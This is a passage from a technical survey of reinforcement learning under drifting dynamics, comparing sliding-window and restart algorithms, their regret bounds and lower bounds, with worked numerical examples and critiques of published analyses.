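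$$D_{\max}\sqrt{B_pWT} = \frac{D_{\max}S\sqrt A\,T}{\sqrt W} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad W = S\sqrt{A}\,\sqrt{T/B_p}.$$

The paper uses a slightly different window, $W = S^{2/3}A^{1/2}\sqrt{T/(B_r+B_p)}$, and states the rate as

$$\tilde O\bigl( S^{2/3}A^{1/2}\; D_{\max}\; T^{3/4}\,(B_r+B_p)^{1/4} \bigr).$$

Using the window derived here and replacing $B_p$ with $B_r + B_p$ changes the factor $S^{2/3}A^{1/2}$ to $S^{1/2}A^{1/4}$. The published rate is therefore valid but a little loose in its dependence on the numbers of states and actions. The powers of the budget and of $T$ do not change, so a budget 16 times as large still doubles the bound.

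For the even rise in $q$ over 10,000 steps, with $B_p = 0.4$, the paper's formulas give a window of about 307 steps and an $\eta$ of about 0.11. The dynamics change by only about 0.012 within a window, so the analysis never has to count a window as a total loss. But even if the operator ran at full speed throughout the window, the L1 radius before widening would be about 1.0, which locates $q$ only to within 0.5. The formulas show how the settings should change as a run gets longer, but they don't give sensible settings for a run this short.

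The exponent of 3/4 comes from widening. A bandit problem has no transitions to estimate, so the widening $\eta$ is unnecessary, and a window of $A^{1/3}(T/B_r)^{2/3}$ gives regret of order $B_r^{1/3}A^{1/3}T^{2/3}$. This matches the optimal rate that Besbes and colleagues established for drifting bandits. If nothing drifts, using all the data with $\eta = 0$ recovers UCRL2's rate of $D_{\max}S\sqrt{AT}$.

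These settings require knowing the budgets in advance, although Cheung and colleagues also give a version that tunes $W$ and $\eta$ automatically.

### When a plain window is enough

Widening is unnecessary if, for every pair of states $s$ and $s'$, there is a single action that, taken in $s$, leads to $s'$ with probability at least $\zeta$ at every step of the run. The learner need not know $\zeta$ or which action it is. The action's average probability of reaching $s'$ over the window is then also at least $\zeta$, so the confidence region always contains a kernel with a diameter of at most $\bar D = 1/\zeta$. The assumption fails in the two-state example because the actions keep swapping roles.

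Without $\eta$, the two largest terms are $\bar D(B_r+B_p)W$ for outdated data and $\bar D S\sqrt A\,T/\sqrt W$ for sampling error. They are equal when $W$ is proportional to $T^{2/3}$, and the paper states the resulting rate as

$$\tilde O\bigl( S^{2/3}A^{1/2}\; \bar D\; T^{2/3}\,(B_r+B_p+1)^{1/3} \bigr).$$

The machine meets the condition for travel between different states, which is all the proof needs. Running at full speed always has at least a 0.10 chance of breaking a working machine, and a broken machine always works again after one step, so $\bar D$ is 10. With the paper's formula, the window for the even rise grows from about 307 steps to about 720.

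Cheung and colleagues apply this result to a shop that stocks one product, pays a fixed cost for each order and loses any sale that it cannot fill. The state is the stock level, from 0 up to the shelf capacity $S$, and the distribution of demand drifts. If every demand from 0 to $S$ has probability at least $\zeta$ each day, a shop that fills its shelf has at least that probability of ending the day at any given stock level, whatever level it started from.

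The shop also can't observe the cost of lost sales, because when it sells out it doesn't see how many more customers would have bought. The solution is to credit the shop for each sale it makes instead of charging it for each one it loses. This shifts all the rewards on a given day by the same amount, the cost of a lost sale times the expected demand, so the regret stays the same. The rate is then $\bar D(B_r+B_p+1)^{1/3}S\,T^{2/3}$.

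Cheung and colleagues describe the condition on demand as mild, but it can make $\bar D$ enormous. There are $S+1$ demand levels that each need probability at least $\zeta$, so $\bar D$ is at least $S+1$. For realistic demand it can be much larger. Suppose demand follows a Poisson distribution with an average of ten a day and the shelf holds 30. The chance of a demand of exactly 30 is about 1.7 in ten million, which puts $\bar D$ at nearly six million. The true diameter is about 22,000 days, because the shop can end a day with a full shelf only if nobody buys anything. Ending a day with a full shelf hardly matters for profit, yet its rarity dominates both figures. (These calculations are not from the paper.)

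### What the simulations tested

Cheung and colleagues tested SWUCRL2-CW in a simulated MDP with two states, two actions and 5,000 steps. One action always kept the agent in its current state, and the other moved it to the other state with a probability that oscillated between 0.2 and 0.8. The rewards also oscillated. The paper's formulas give a full cycle of about 364 steps in the slow settings and 28 in the fast ones. The comparison methods were UCRL2 and a version of it that restarted every 292 steps.

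Averaged over 50 runs, SWUCRL2-CW and its self-tuning version earned at least 20% more reward than both comparison methods in three of the four combinations of slow and fast drift. In the fourth, with fast-changing transitions and slow-changing rewards, the advantage was 12%. Cheung and colleagues credit confidence widening for the method's robustness to changing transitions.

The experiment doesn't support that explanation, because it didn't include the same window without widening for comparison. The environment also satisfied the reachability assumption, since the action for moving always had at least a 0.2 chance of success. The paper's own theorem shows that widening is unnecessary under that assumption.

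It is also unclear how much the algorithm learned about the transitions. The published formula for $W$ gives windows of at most about 40 steps here, even in the more generous version that Cheung and colleagues published in 2020. With the published confidence radius, the learner would need at least 74 visits to a pair within the window before it could rule out any next-state distribution. The experiment's description doesn't give the window or the constants used. The rewards, as printed, also ranged from -2.8 to 3.2, although the theory assumes means between 0 and 1.

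### Weighted forgetting in linear models

*Efficient Learning in Non-Stationary Linear Markov Decision Processes* (Touati and Vincent, 2020) replaces the window with weights on past data that shrink by a constant factor with each new episode. Each episode lasts $H$ steps and starts afresh. The method is for problems with too many states to count each state-action pair separately. In a linear MDP, $d$ known features describe each state-action pair, and the rewards and transition probabilities are linear functions of those features, with unknown coefficients that may drift.

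OPT-WLSVI works backwards from the last step of an episode, using weighted regression to predict the immediate reward plus the value of the next state, without estimating the transition kernel. It then adds a bonus for uncertainty. With a weight factor of 0.99, an observation from 100 episodes ago has about 37% of its original weight. The effective sample size never exceeds 199 episodes however long the run, so there is always some reason to keep exploring. Over $K$ episodes with a variation budget of $\Delta$, the regret is at most of order $d^{5/4}H^2\Delta^{1/4}K^{3/4}$.

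While working on this, Touati and Vincent found an error in earlier analyses of forgetting in linear bandits, where the features predict only an immediate reward. A 2019 paper by Cheung, Simchi-Levi and Zhu claimed that drift could shift a windowed regression estimate by no more than the total drift in the window. The proof relied on a certain product of matrices being positive semi-definite, which is not always true. Three later papers using weighting, restarts and randomised exploration repeated the mistake.

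Regression can magnify drift, as the following example (not from the paper) shows. Suppose one option has features $(1, 0)$ and another has $(1, 0.1)$. At first the coefficients are 0.51 and 0, and the learner tries the first option and earns 0.51. The first coefficient then falls to 0.50, and the learner tries the second option and earns 0.50. An exact fit to both results leaves the first coefficient at 0.51 and sets the second to -0.1. A drift of 0.01 has produced an error ten times as large in the second coefficient, because the change over time is fitted as an effect of the feature that distinguishes the options. Similarly, the plain window failed in the two-state example because its data on different actions came from different times.

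Touati and Vincent's correction multiplies the drift term by $\sqrt{dW/\lambda}$, where $\lambda$ is the strength of the regression's penalty on large coefficients. Leaving out $d$ and constants, drift now contributes $\Delta W^{3/2}$ to the regret bound instead of $\Delta W$, while sampling error still contributes $K/\sqrt W$. Setting $W = \sqrt{K/\Delta}$ makes the two terms equal and gives a regret bound of order $\Delta^{1/4}K^{3/4}$. The earlier papers claimed $\Delta^{1/3}K^{2/3}$, which would have matched the known lower bound.

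SWUCRL2-CW does not have this flaw. Its estimate for each state-action pair is a plain average of the observations in the window, so the drift error can't exceed the largest change since any of those observations.

### Restless bandits

In a restless bandit problem, a decision maker chooses a few of $N$ processes to act on at each step, but all of them keep changing. For example, a health service might call a few patients each day while every patient's condition keeps changing. Each process, or arm, is a small MDP with two actions, act or wait. Treating all the arms as one large MDP quickly becomes impractical, since ten arms with three states each have 59,049 joint states.

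*Non-Stationary Restless Multi-Armed Bandits with Provable Guarantee* (Hung, Hsieh and Wang, 2025) gives each arm its own window and widening term. Its algorithm, NS-Whittle, runs extended value iteration separately for each arm, with a penalty for acting on it. The penalty links the arms because it must be high enough to keep the total number of actions within the limit. The algorithm then acts on the arms where acting appears worthwhile despite the penalty. For $N$ arms with $|\mathcal S|$ states each, the stated regret is of order $N^2|\mathcal S|^{1/2}B^{1/4}T^{3/4}$, apart from a factor that depends on the allowed probability of error. Treating all the arms as one MDP would give a bound that grows exponentially with $N$.

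The result assumes that the learner knows the rewards, that the ideal price stays below a fixed limit, and that every nonzero transition probability exceeds some minimum. The bound is inversely proportional to that minimum. Hung and colleagues also use a relaxed form of regret, which compares discounted values as though the current dynamics would last forever, and they list this as a limitation. The exponent of the budget is 3/4 in the introduction but 1/4 in the abstract, and the terms of the theorem support 1/4. They state that the theorem holds with probability at least $1 - 6\delta' - N/\delta$, which is negative for any $\delta$ below 1 and is probably a misprint. The paper reports no experiments.

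Widening may not be necessary here. It solved a problem with the diameter in undiscounted MDPs, but discounting already limits how much the values of two states can differ. A plain window might therefore achieve a rate of $T^{2/3}$ for restless bandits, although this is an inference and not a result from the paper.

### Continuous control

Researchers have also used sliding windows in robotics, where the states are continuous quantities such as angles and speeds. In *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Control under Time-Varying Dynamics*, Iten, Lee and colleagues (2026) describe a system by a function $f_n$ that gives the next state in episode $n$, apart from random noise. Their variation budget limits the sum of the changes in this function between consecutive episodes, measuring each change with a norm that reflects both its size and its roughness.

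The learner fits a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives a prediction and a measure of uncertainty for every state and action. This uncertainty shrinks as data accumulate, even if most of the data are out of date, so under drift a model trained on the whole history can make wrong predictions with low uncertainty. For a model fitted to the last $w$ episodes, Iten and colleagues bound the prediction error by the usual uncertainty plus the drift over those episodes multiplied by a factor that grows at least as fast as $\sqrt w$. As in Touati and Vincent's corrected analysis, keeping more data adds more drift to the bound and also increases the factor that multiplies it.

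The learner chooses the policy with the highest predicted return plus a bonus for visiting states and actions where the model is uncertain. The drift term is the same for every policy, so it doesn't affect the choice. The learner also doesn't need confidence widening, because every episode has a fixed length and a state's value can't exceed the reward available in one episode, whatever the diameter of the estimated model.

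Iten and colleagues tested the method on a simulated pendulum whose maximum available force dropped rapidly partway through the run. The sliding-window version and a version that periodically cleared its data both recovered, but a learner that kept all its data failed to adapt. They also report that the method outperformed existing model-based methods on other control tasks with changing dynamics. The pendulum test favours forgetting because the drop immediately made almost everything learned about strong pushes useless. Under slow wear, older data would stay useful for longer, and the choice of window would matter more.

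## How do restart algorithms learn under drift?

A restart algorithm discards all its data at intervals and learns afresh, usually with a method designed for fixed dynamics. Restart algorithms, like sliding windows, belong to online learning and aim for low dynamic regret. They are easier to analyse than sliding windows because an existing guarantee for fixed dynamics applies to each stretch between restarts. The main decision is how long to wait between restarts.

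### Balancing learning against drift

A restart algorithm can split a run of $T$ steps into blocks of $m$ steps and run UCRL2 from scratch in each one. The argument here simplifies the published proofs and omits constants and logarithms. With fixed dynamics, UCRL2's regret in one block is about $D_{\max}S\sqrt{Am}$. There are $T/m$ blocks, so the total regret from learning is about $D_{\max}S\sqrt{A}\,T/\sqrt m$, which falls as blocks get longer.

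Longer blocks also leave more time for the data to go out of date. Suppose the rewards and dynamics vary by $B_i$ within block $i$. Ortner and colleagues prove that a change of this size alters the best average reward by at most $D_{\max}B_i$. A policy learned from the block's data therefore loses about that much per step, or $mD_{\max}B_i$ over the block. The $B_i$ add up to at most the whole budget, $B = B_r + B_p$, which gives

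$$\text{regret} \;\lesssim\; \frac{D_{\max}S\sqrt A\,T}{\sqrt m} + D_{\max}B\,m .$$

The two terms are equal when $m = (S\sqrt A\,T/B)^{2/3}$, and the regret is then of order $D_{\max}S^{2/3}A^{1/3}B^{1/3}T^{2/3}$.

The bound doesn't depend on when the drift occurs. It is the same for a single jump, which spoils one block, as for an even drift, which slightly spoils every block. For the machine whose $q$ rises evenly from 0.10 to 0.30 over 10,000 steps, $B$ is 0.4 and the best block is about 1,550 steps, so the operator would restart six times.

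### The first variational bound for general MDPs

Jaksch, Ortner and Auer had already added restarts to UCRL2 in 2010, for environments with at most $L$ abrupt changes. Their version restarts at steps $i^3/(L+1)^2$ for $i = 1, 2, 3, \dots$ and has regret of order $L^{1/3}T^{2/3}D_{\max}S\sqrt A$. This schedule suits a few jumps but not gradual drift. For the even rise, $L$ is 9,999, so the schedule never leaves more than three steps between restarts.

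In 2019, Ortner and colleagues replaced the number of changes with the variation. Phase $i$ of their algorithm lasts about $i^2/B^2$ steps, so the schedule doesn't depend on $T$. For the even rise, the first phase lasts 7 steps and the sixteenth lasts 1,600, and the run ends during the seventeenth. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the regret is at most

$$74\, B^{1/3}\, T^{2/3}\, D_{\max} S \sqrt{A \log(16S^2AT^5/\delta)} .$$

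The dependence on $S$ and $A$ is slightly worse than in the block argument because the phase lengths ignore both. The improvement over the older bound is greatest when there are many small changes. (Ortner and colleagues write that the older bound becomes trivial once $L$ is of order $T^{1/3}$, but $L^{1/3}T^{2/3}$ grows more slowly than $T$ until $L$ itself is of order $T$.)

Within each phase, the learner widens UCRL2's confidence regions by the amount that the rewards and dynamics vary during that phase. With high probability, the widened regions contain every kernel that occurs in the phase, so the optimistic model's reward is at least as high as the true model's and its state values span at most $D_{\max}$. SWUCRL2-CW instead uses a single width for the whole run, and its regret bound grows as $B^{1/4}T^{3/4}$.

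To get the better rate, the learner must know the variation within each phase as well as the total. An upper limit on each phase's variation is enough, but the regret then depends on that limit. An operator who knows only the total of 0.4 must allow for a jump of 0.4 in every phase. The drift part of the bound then grows as $D_{\max}BT$, which is no better than losing a fixed amount at every step. A limit on the rate of drift would solve this problem, since the variation in a phase is at most that rate limit times the length of the phase.

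Ortner and colleagues also consider setting the widening to zero, so that the schedule needs only the total amount of variation. The bound keeps its form, except that $\hat D$ replaces $D_{\max}$. Here $\hat D$ is the largest diameter of any kernel formed by averaging each state-action pair's distribution over a set of time steps, which can differ between pairs. In their example, which resembles the earlier two-state one, such averages can leave the states disconnected, so $\hat D$ is infinite. For the machine, however, every such average has a breakdown probability between 0.10 and 0.30, so $\hat D$ and $D_{\max}$ are both 10 and the operator doesn't need to know the variation in each phase.

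### RestartQ-UCB

Mao and colleagues applied restarts to Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action without estimating the transition kernel. Their algorithm, RestartQ-UCB, is for problems with episodes of $H$ steps. For each step $h$, state $s$ and action $a$, it stores $Q_h(s,a)$, an optimistic estimate of the reward from that point to the end of the episode.

The algorithm divides the run into epochs, each made up of consecutive episodes. At the start of an epoch, it resets every estimate to $H-h+1$, the most that anyone could earn in the remaining steps. It then always takes the action with the highest estimate. It groups its visits to each combination of step, state and action into stages, starting with a stage of $H$ visits and making each later one about $1+1/H$ times as long. In the simpler version of the algorithm, the update at the end of a stage is

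$$Q_h(s,a) \leftarrow \min\Bigl\{ Q_h(s,a),\;\; \bar r + \bar v + \sqrt{\tfrac{H^2\iota}{n}} + \sqrt{\tfrac{\iota}{n}} \Bigr\}.$$

Here $n$ is the number of visits in the stage, $\bar r$ is their average reward and $\bar v$ is the average estimated value of the states that followed. The square-root terms are a bonus for uncertainty, with $\iota = \log(2/\delta)$.

Because of the minimum, an estimate can only fall during an epoch. If the operator tries full speed while $q$ is 0.30, its estimate drops and can't recover during that epoch, even if the machine becomes much safer. The next restart resets every estimate to its maximum, so the operator tries full speed again.

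The original update also includes a bonus for drift within the epoch, which requires the same local information as the 2019 algorithm. Mao and colleagues prove that the learner can omit this bonus without changing the rate. The bonus is the same for every action, so it has little effect on which action looks best. Without it, the estimates can be lower than the true values, but the error is limited because it builds up over at most $H$ steps.

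The learner still needs the total budget to choose the number of epochs, $E$. In outline (a reconstruction, not the paper's proof), the sharpest version of the algorithm pays about $H\sqrt{SATE}$ for learning and $HT\Delta/E$ for drift. Setting these equal gives the published formula,

$$E = S^{-1/3}A^{-1/3}\Delta^{2/3}T^{1/3},$$

and the regret is

$$\tilde O\bigl(S^{1/3}A^{1/3}\Delta^{1/3}H\,T^{2/3}\bigr).$$

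$S$ and $A$ are the numbers of states and actions, an episode lasts $H$ steps, and the whole run lasts $T$ steps. $\Delta$ is the combined budget for changes in rewards and dynamics, measured by the episodic convention. The regret bound is within a factor of $H^{1/3}$ of the known lower bound. In the simpler version, the regret bound has a factor of $H^{5/3}$ instead of $H$, and the formula for $E$ has an extra factor of $H^{-2/3}$.

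These formulas are meant for long runs. If the machine's 10,000 steps are divided into 100 daily episodes of 100 steps each, the even rise has a $\Delta$ of about 40, and the sharper formula gives more than 150 epochs for a run of 100 episodes. The simpler formula gives seven or eight epochs, but its theorem requires $T$ to be at least of order $SA\Delta H^2$, which is more than a million steps.

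Mao and colleagues tested the algorithm on a "combination lock", a problem designed to make exploration difficult. *Efficient Restarts in Non-Stationary Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Nonaka, Ambrozak and colleagues, 2025) describes the problem. The agent's first action leads to one of two locks, and it must then choose the correct action at every step to receive a reward of 0.25 or 1 at the end. A mistake sends it to a state where it can earn very little for the rest of the episode.

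Under abrupt changes, RestartQ-UCB earned 1.36 times as much reward as the same algorithm without restarts, averaged over 30 runs. It earned 2.52 times as much as a method that restarted but explored by choosing random actions, so restarting was not enough without good exploration. LSVI-UCB-Restart, a linear-regression method from *Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2020), earned almost as much as RestartQ-UCB, but RestartQ-UCB took only 0.18% as much computing time. Mao and colleagues attribute most of that difference to giving the regression a separate feature for every state-action pair, so the difference could be smaller on a problem with a more compact description.

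They also apply the method to a shop that sells a series of related products, such as successive models of a phone. Each product is an episode. Demand can change over a product's life without using the variation budget, because the budget counts only differences between products at the same stage of life. In another application, the drift comes from a teammate who is also learning. Regret is calculated with the teammate's sequence of policies held fixed, so it doesn't count any reward lost because the learner's behaviour led the teammate to choose worse policies.

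### What full forgetting wastes

Nonaka and colleagues identify two inefficiencies in RestartQ-UCB. It discards everything it has learned at each restart, even what is still accurate, and it restarts on schedule even when its policy still works.

A partial restart addresses the first problem by raising each estimate only as far as the drift could have raised the true value. For rewards and transitions that vary by $\Delta_r$ and $\Delta_p$, this increase is at most

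$$\Delta_r + \tfrac12\,\Delta_p\,Q_{\max},$$

where $Q_{\max}$ is the smaller of the highest optimal values before and after the change. Take a lock with five steps, and suppose the final rewards of 0.25 and 1 may have swapped. A full restart sets every first-step estimate to 5, although no policy can earn that much. A partial restart adds 0.75, which raises an accurate estimate of 0.25 to 1, exactly its new value if the swap happened. The learner must know the budgets, however, and its old estimates must not already be too low. If the budgets are only loose upper limits, a partial restart is almost the same as a full one.

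An adaptive restart addresses the second problem by comparing rewards over a window of several episodes. Let $r_C$ be the reward in the latest window, $r_B$ the highest reward in any window so far and $r_L$ the reward in the first window, when the agent was still learning. With enough time left for $k$ more windows, the agent restarts if

$$k\,r_C < r_L + (k-1)\,r_B .$$

We assume that an algorithm that restarts relearns for one window and then returns to its best performance. If the reward per window is 90 without a restart, 40 during relearning and 100 afterwards, restarting is worthwhile only if more than six windows remain.

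This rule misses improvements that the agent can't observe under its current policy. An operator who runs the machine at low speed earns 0.8 per step whatever happens to $q$, so a fall in $q$ from 0.30 to 0.10 never triggers a restart. Nonaka and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and suggest adding occasional scheduled restarts.

A third method, the selective restart, adjusts only the estimates on paths leading to a state-action pair whose observed value has changed by more than the drift limit allows. Its update formula is a heuristic without a proof.

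| Method | Environment | Reduction in regret compared with RestartQ-UCB |
|---|---|---|
| Partial and adaptive restarts | Random MDP | 74% |
| Partial and adaptive restarts | Lock, abrupt changes | 45% |
| Selective restarts | Lock, abrupt changes | 91% |

The results for partial and adaptive restarts support the diagnosis. In the random MDP, the published formula makes RestartQ-UCB restart about every 380 episodes, and Nonaka and colleagues observed that most of these restarts were unnecessary. The 91% figure is harder to interpret because the selective method used a different learning algorithm, RandomizedQ, which the experiment didn't test with ordinary restarts. The selective method's regret also began to build up later in the run.

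Each experiment had only five runs. The comparison used RestartQ-UCB with $\delta = 2$, which makes $\iota$ zero and removes the bonus for uncertainty. This setting worked best in practice, but it is outside the range the theorem allows, so the regret guarantee does not cover the version that Nonaka and colleagues tested.

### Restarting a policy

Jali, Pathak and colleagues (2025), in *Natural Policy Gradient for Average Reward Non-Stationary RL*, combine restarts with a method that adjusts the policy directly. Their algorithm, NS-NAC, has a "critic" that estimates action values relative to the average reward and an "actor" that updates the probability of each action:

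$$\pi_{t+1}(a \mid s) \propto \pi_t(a \mid s)\, \exp\bigl(\beta\, Q_t(s,a)\bigr).$$

Repeated multiplication can push an action's probability close to zero, and the learner is then unlikely to detect it if the action improves. NS-NAC therefore divides the run into $N$ segments and starts each one with equal probabilities for all actions and fresh value estimates.

It also forgets gradually between restarts. Each new observation moves the critic's estimate part of the way towards the latest result, so the influence of older observations fades. The step size is $(B/T)^{1/3}$ for the critic and $\beta = (B/T)^{1/2}$ for the actor, and the number of segments is $B^{5/6}T^{1/6}$. For the even rise, the step sizes are about 0.034 and 0.006 and there are about two segments, so the algorithm restarts only once and forgets mostly through these gradual updates.

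The regret is of order $S^{1/2}A^{1/2}B^{1/6}T^{5/6}$. (A table in the paper's appendix gives exponents of 1/9 and 8/9, which contradict the theorem.) With a fixed budget, halving the average regret per step takes a run 64 times as long, compared with 8 times for a rate of $T^{2/3}$. Jali and colleagues suspect the analysis is loose, because the proof for the actor needs a bound on the critic's error while the proof for the critic bounds the square of that error.

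The theorem also assumes that every policy the algorithm might use keeps visiting the states that matter to the optimal policy. The machine comes close to violating this assumption. When $q$ is low, the best policy runs at full speed and regularly visits the broken state, but a policy that rarely runs at full speed hardly ever visits it, which makes the constants in the bound very large.

### Restarts compared with windows

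| Method | Forgetting | Required knowledge | Regret in the drift limit and $T$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restarted UCRL2 (2010) | Restarts | Number of changes | $L^{1/3}T^{2/3}$ |
| Gajane and colleagues | Window | Number of changes | $L^{1/3}T^{2/3}$ |
| Ortner and colleagues | Restarts | Total variation and variation in each phase | $B^{1/3}T^{2/3}$ |
| SWUCRL2-CW | Window | Total variation | $B^{1/4}T^{3/4}$ |
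| RestartQ-UCB | Restarts | Total episodic variation | $\Delta^{1/3}T^{2/3}$ |
| NS-NAC | Restarts and step sizes | Total variation | $B^{1/6}T^{5/6}$ |

The first two methods have the same rate, so restarting is not inherently better or worse than using a window. The other differences come from what the learner knows, how it learns, and whether the problem has episodes.

Restarts usually need less memory than sliding windows. A sliding-window learner must store its last $W$ observations so it can remove them one by one, whereas a restart learner can keep running totals and reset them to zero. *A Simple Approach for Non-stationary Linear Bandits* (2021) describes the same advantage for regression, where the restart method processes each observation once but the window method must scan its stored data repeatedly. Some restart methods do store data, such as LSVI-UCB-Restart, which keeps the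 whole history of the current epoch, but restarting reduces computation by keeping that history short.

For slow drift, a window makes better use of the data because it never starts from nothing. The sampling-plus-drift radius for the machine shows the size of the difference. With the even rise and full speed on half the steps, the best window is about 1,320 steps and gives a radius of about 0.16. A restart learner's radius is large just after each restart and later grows with drift. Its average over a block is lowest, at about 0.20, when the block is about 3,300 steps. Under any rate limit, this calculation makes the best average radius for restarts about 26% larger than the best window's. (The comparison is not from a paper, and it concerns the precision of the estimate rather than regret.)

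How long a restart learner keeps using old data after a jump depends on when the jump falls within a block. If a restart is about to happen, the learner soon discards the old data. If the jump comes late in a long block but well before the restart, the learner relies mostly on old data until the restart. With blocks of 3,300 steps, the average wait is 1,650 steps, while the 1,320-step window drops old data steadily and has replaced all of it after 1,320 steps.

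The ideal response to a jump is to restart immediately. In the abrupt-change experiments of *A Simple Approach for Non-stationary Linear Bandits*, an oracle that knew when the jumps would happen performed best, and a learner that ignored drift performed worst. *Restarted Bayesian Online Change-point Detection for Non-Stationary Markov Decision Processes* (2023) also uses an oracle as its standard for optimal regret, and tests that trigger restarts are designed to approximate it. In *Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, the advantage of methods with restarts over those without was larger when the dynamics jumped than when they changed gradually. Those jumps cycled through the same five MDPs, so the restarting learner repeatedly discarded knowledge that would have been useful later.

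Direct comparisons of sliding windows and restarts are less conclusive. In simulations by Cheung and colleagues, SWUCRL2-CW collected more reward than restarted UCRL2. But the restart interval covered most of a cycle of change in the slow settings and about ten cycles in the fast ones, so restarted UCRL2 often combined data from very different conditions. Its lower reward may reflect a poor choice of interval rather than a weakness of restarts.

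Jali and colleagues compared NS-NAC with SWUCRL2-CW, the 2019 restart algorithm and RestartQ-UCB in a synthetic MDP, including a run of 250,000 steps. They report that NS-NAC performed about as well as the other three even though its proven rate is the weakest, so the proven rates predicted performance poorly, at least in that environment.

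## What does a dynamic regret bound promise?

A dynamic regret bound holds for every sequence of rewards and dynamics within the variation budget, so the hardest sequence determines its size. A lower bound is a level of regret that every algorithm must reach or exceed on at least one such sequence. All the bounds in this section come from online learning.

The table leaves out constants and logarithms. Mao and colleagues proved both of the MDP lower bounds in the table. Double-Restart Q-UCB is their self-tuning version of RestartQ-UCB. MASTER, from *Non-stationary Reinforcement Learning without Prior Knowledge* (2021), restarts when its tests detect a change.

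| Setting | Method | Required knowledge of drift | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bandit | Besbes and colleagues | Total variation | $A^{1/3}B^{1/3}T^{2/3}$ |
| Bandit | Lower bound | | $A^{1/3}B^{1/3}T^{2/3}$ |
| Average reward | Ortner and colleagues | Total variation and variation in each phase | $S A^{1/2} D B^{1/3} T^{2/3}$ |
| Average reward | SWUCRL2-CW | Total variation | $S^{2/3}A^{1/2} D B^{1/4} T^{3/4}$ |
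| Average reward | Lower bound | | $S^{1/3}A^{1/3}D^{2/3}B^{1/3}T^{2/3}$ |
| Episodes | RestartQ-UCB | Total variation | $S^{1/3}A^{1/3}H\Delta^{1/3}T^{2/3}$ |
| Episodes | Double-Restart Q-UCB | None | $S^{1/3}A^{1/3}H\Delta^{1/3}T^{2/3} + H^{3/4}T^{3/4}$ |
| Episodes | MASTER | None | $S^{1/3}A^{1/3}H^{5/3}\Delta^{1/3}T^{2/3}$ |
| Episodes | Lower bound | | $S^{1/3}A^{1/3}H^{2/3}\Delta^{1/3}T^{2/3}$ |
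| Linear MDP, episodes | OPT-WLSVI | Total variation | $d^{5/4}H^{5/4}\Delta^{1/4}T^{3/4}$ |

Here $D$ is the largest diameter at any step, $B$ is the step-to-step variation, and $\Delta$ is the episodic variation, so the average-reward and episodic rows are not directly comparable.

For bandits, the upper and lower bounds match. Zhang (2026), in *Variance-Aware Non-Stationary Bandits*, shows how the best possible regret depends on both the drift and the noise in the rewards, to within one logarithmic factor. With less noise, the learner needs fewer samples to estimate rewards. But like the operator who runs the machine at low speed, it still incurs regret when it checks actions that may have improved while it wasn't using them.

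For MDPs, the best upper bounds match the lower bounds in the powers of $T$ and of the budget, but not in every other factor. SWUCRL2-CW's regret bound exceeds the lower bound by a further factor of $(T/B)^{1/12}$. For the machine with a budget of 0.4 over 10,000 steps, this factor is only about 2.3, so the difference between $T^{3/4}$ and $T^{2/3}$ matters less than it may appear.

### Why every learner must lose this much

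Mao and colleagues prove the average-reward bound with a problem that has essentially two states, one that gives a reward of 1 per step and one that gives no reward. The process leaves the rewarding state with probability $\delta$ at each step, whatever the learner does. In the other state, the learner chooses among $SA$ actions. One good action leads back to the rewarding state with probability $\delta + \varepsilon$, and the rest do so with probability $\delta$. The diameter is $1/\delta$.

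Always choosing the good action raises the average reward by about $\varepsilon D/4$ per step. Finding it takes time because $\varepsilon$ is small and there are many actions to try. The run has $L$ segments of $T_0$ steps, and nature draws a new good action at random at the start of each. If $\varepsilon$ is proportional to $\sqrt{SA/(T_0D)}$, a segment ends before the learner can reliably identify its good action, and the loss in that segment is of order $\sqrt{SADT_0}$. Over all $L$ segments, the loss is of order $\sqrt{SADTL}$.

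More segments therefore mean more regret, but every switch changes a next-state distribution by $2\varepsilon$ in L1 distance. The budget requires $2\varepsilon L \le B$, and $\varepsilon$ has to be larger when segments are shorter. The largest number of segments that fits is of order

$$L \approx B^{2/3}\,(TD)^{1/3}\,(SA)^{-1/3},$$

and substituting this into $\sqrt{SADTL}$ gives the lower bound in the table.

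A rate shows how regret grows, but it can be a very poor guide to the amount. Suppose there are 100 state-action pairs, a diameter of 10, a budget of 1 and a million steps. With the constants from the proof, nature can switch the good action about 164 times, roughly every 6,100 steps, and the good action raises the chance of reaching the rewarding state only from 0.100 to 0.103. The proof guarantees a regret of about 250, whereas the rate without its constants gives about 215,000.

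The bound holds even for a learner that knows when the switches happen. The loss comes from learning a new problem after each switch, so detecting changes faster would not remove it.

The episodic version chains together $H$ copies of this problem, one for each step of the episode, each with its own good action. A learner gets only $T_0/H$ observations of each copy per segment, which makes the good actions harder to find. The resulting lower bound is smaller than RestartQ-UCB's upper bound by a factor of $H^{1/3}$, or about 4.6 for episodes of 100 steps. Mao and colleagues suspect that the lower bound is loose, rather than the upper bound. In their construction all the copies change at once, and letting them change at different times might produce a harder problem.

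### When regret per step vanishes

Dividing the average-reward lower bound by $T$ gives

$$\frac{\text{regret}}{T} \approx (SA)^{1/3} D^{2/3} \Bigl(\frac{B}{T}\Bigr)^{1/3},$$

so the loss per step depends on $B/T$, the average drift per step. If the budget stays fixed while the run gets longer, this goes to zero. If the budget grows in proportion to $T$, it stays constant, and in the worst case no learner gets any closer to the benchmark however long it runs.

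Many real systems never stop changing. Suppose $q$ climbs from 0.10 to 0.30 and back every 10,000 steps. Each cycle uses 0.8 of the budget, so a run of 100 cycles needs a budget of 80. A bound of order $B^{1/3}T^{2/3}$ then limits the average loss but doesn't show that it shrinks. (If the cycle is regular, an operator could add its phase to the state and learn a problem that doesn't drift.)

In *Is Prior-Free Black-Box Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning Feasible?*, Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli (2024) point out that the budget grows in proportion to $T$ under gradual drift whose steps never shrink towards zero. They conclude that under gradual change, regret per step can vanish only if the environment settles into a stationary state. This condition is stronger than necessary. Suppose $q$ keeps swinging between 0.10 and 0.30, but the change at step $t$ shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt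 t$. Total variation then grows only as $\sqrt T$, and a bound of order $B^{1/3}T^{2/3}$ becomes $T^{5/6}$, so regret per step vanishes although the environment never settles.

*Online Learning of Whittle Indices for Restless Bandits with Non-Stationary Transition Kernels* (2025) has the same condition for restless bandits, that variation must grow more slowly than the number of episodes $T$. For an arm with variation $V$, its bound is of order

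$$T^{2/3}\Bigl(V + \frac{2T}{J}\Bigr)^{1/3} + \sqrt{TJ},$$

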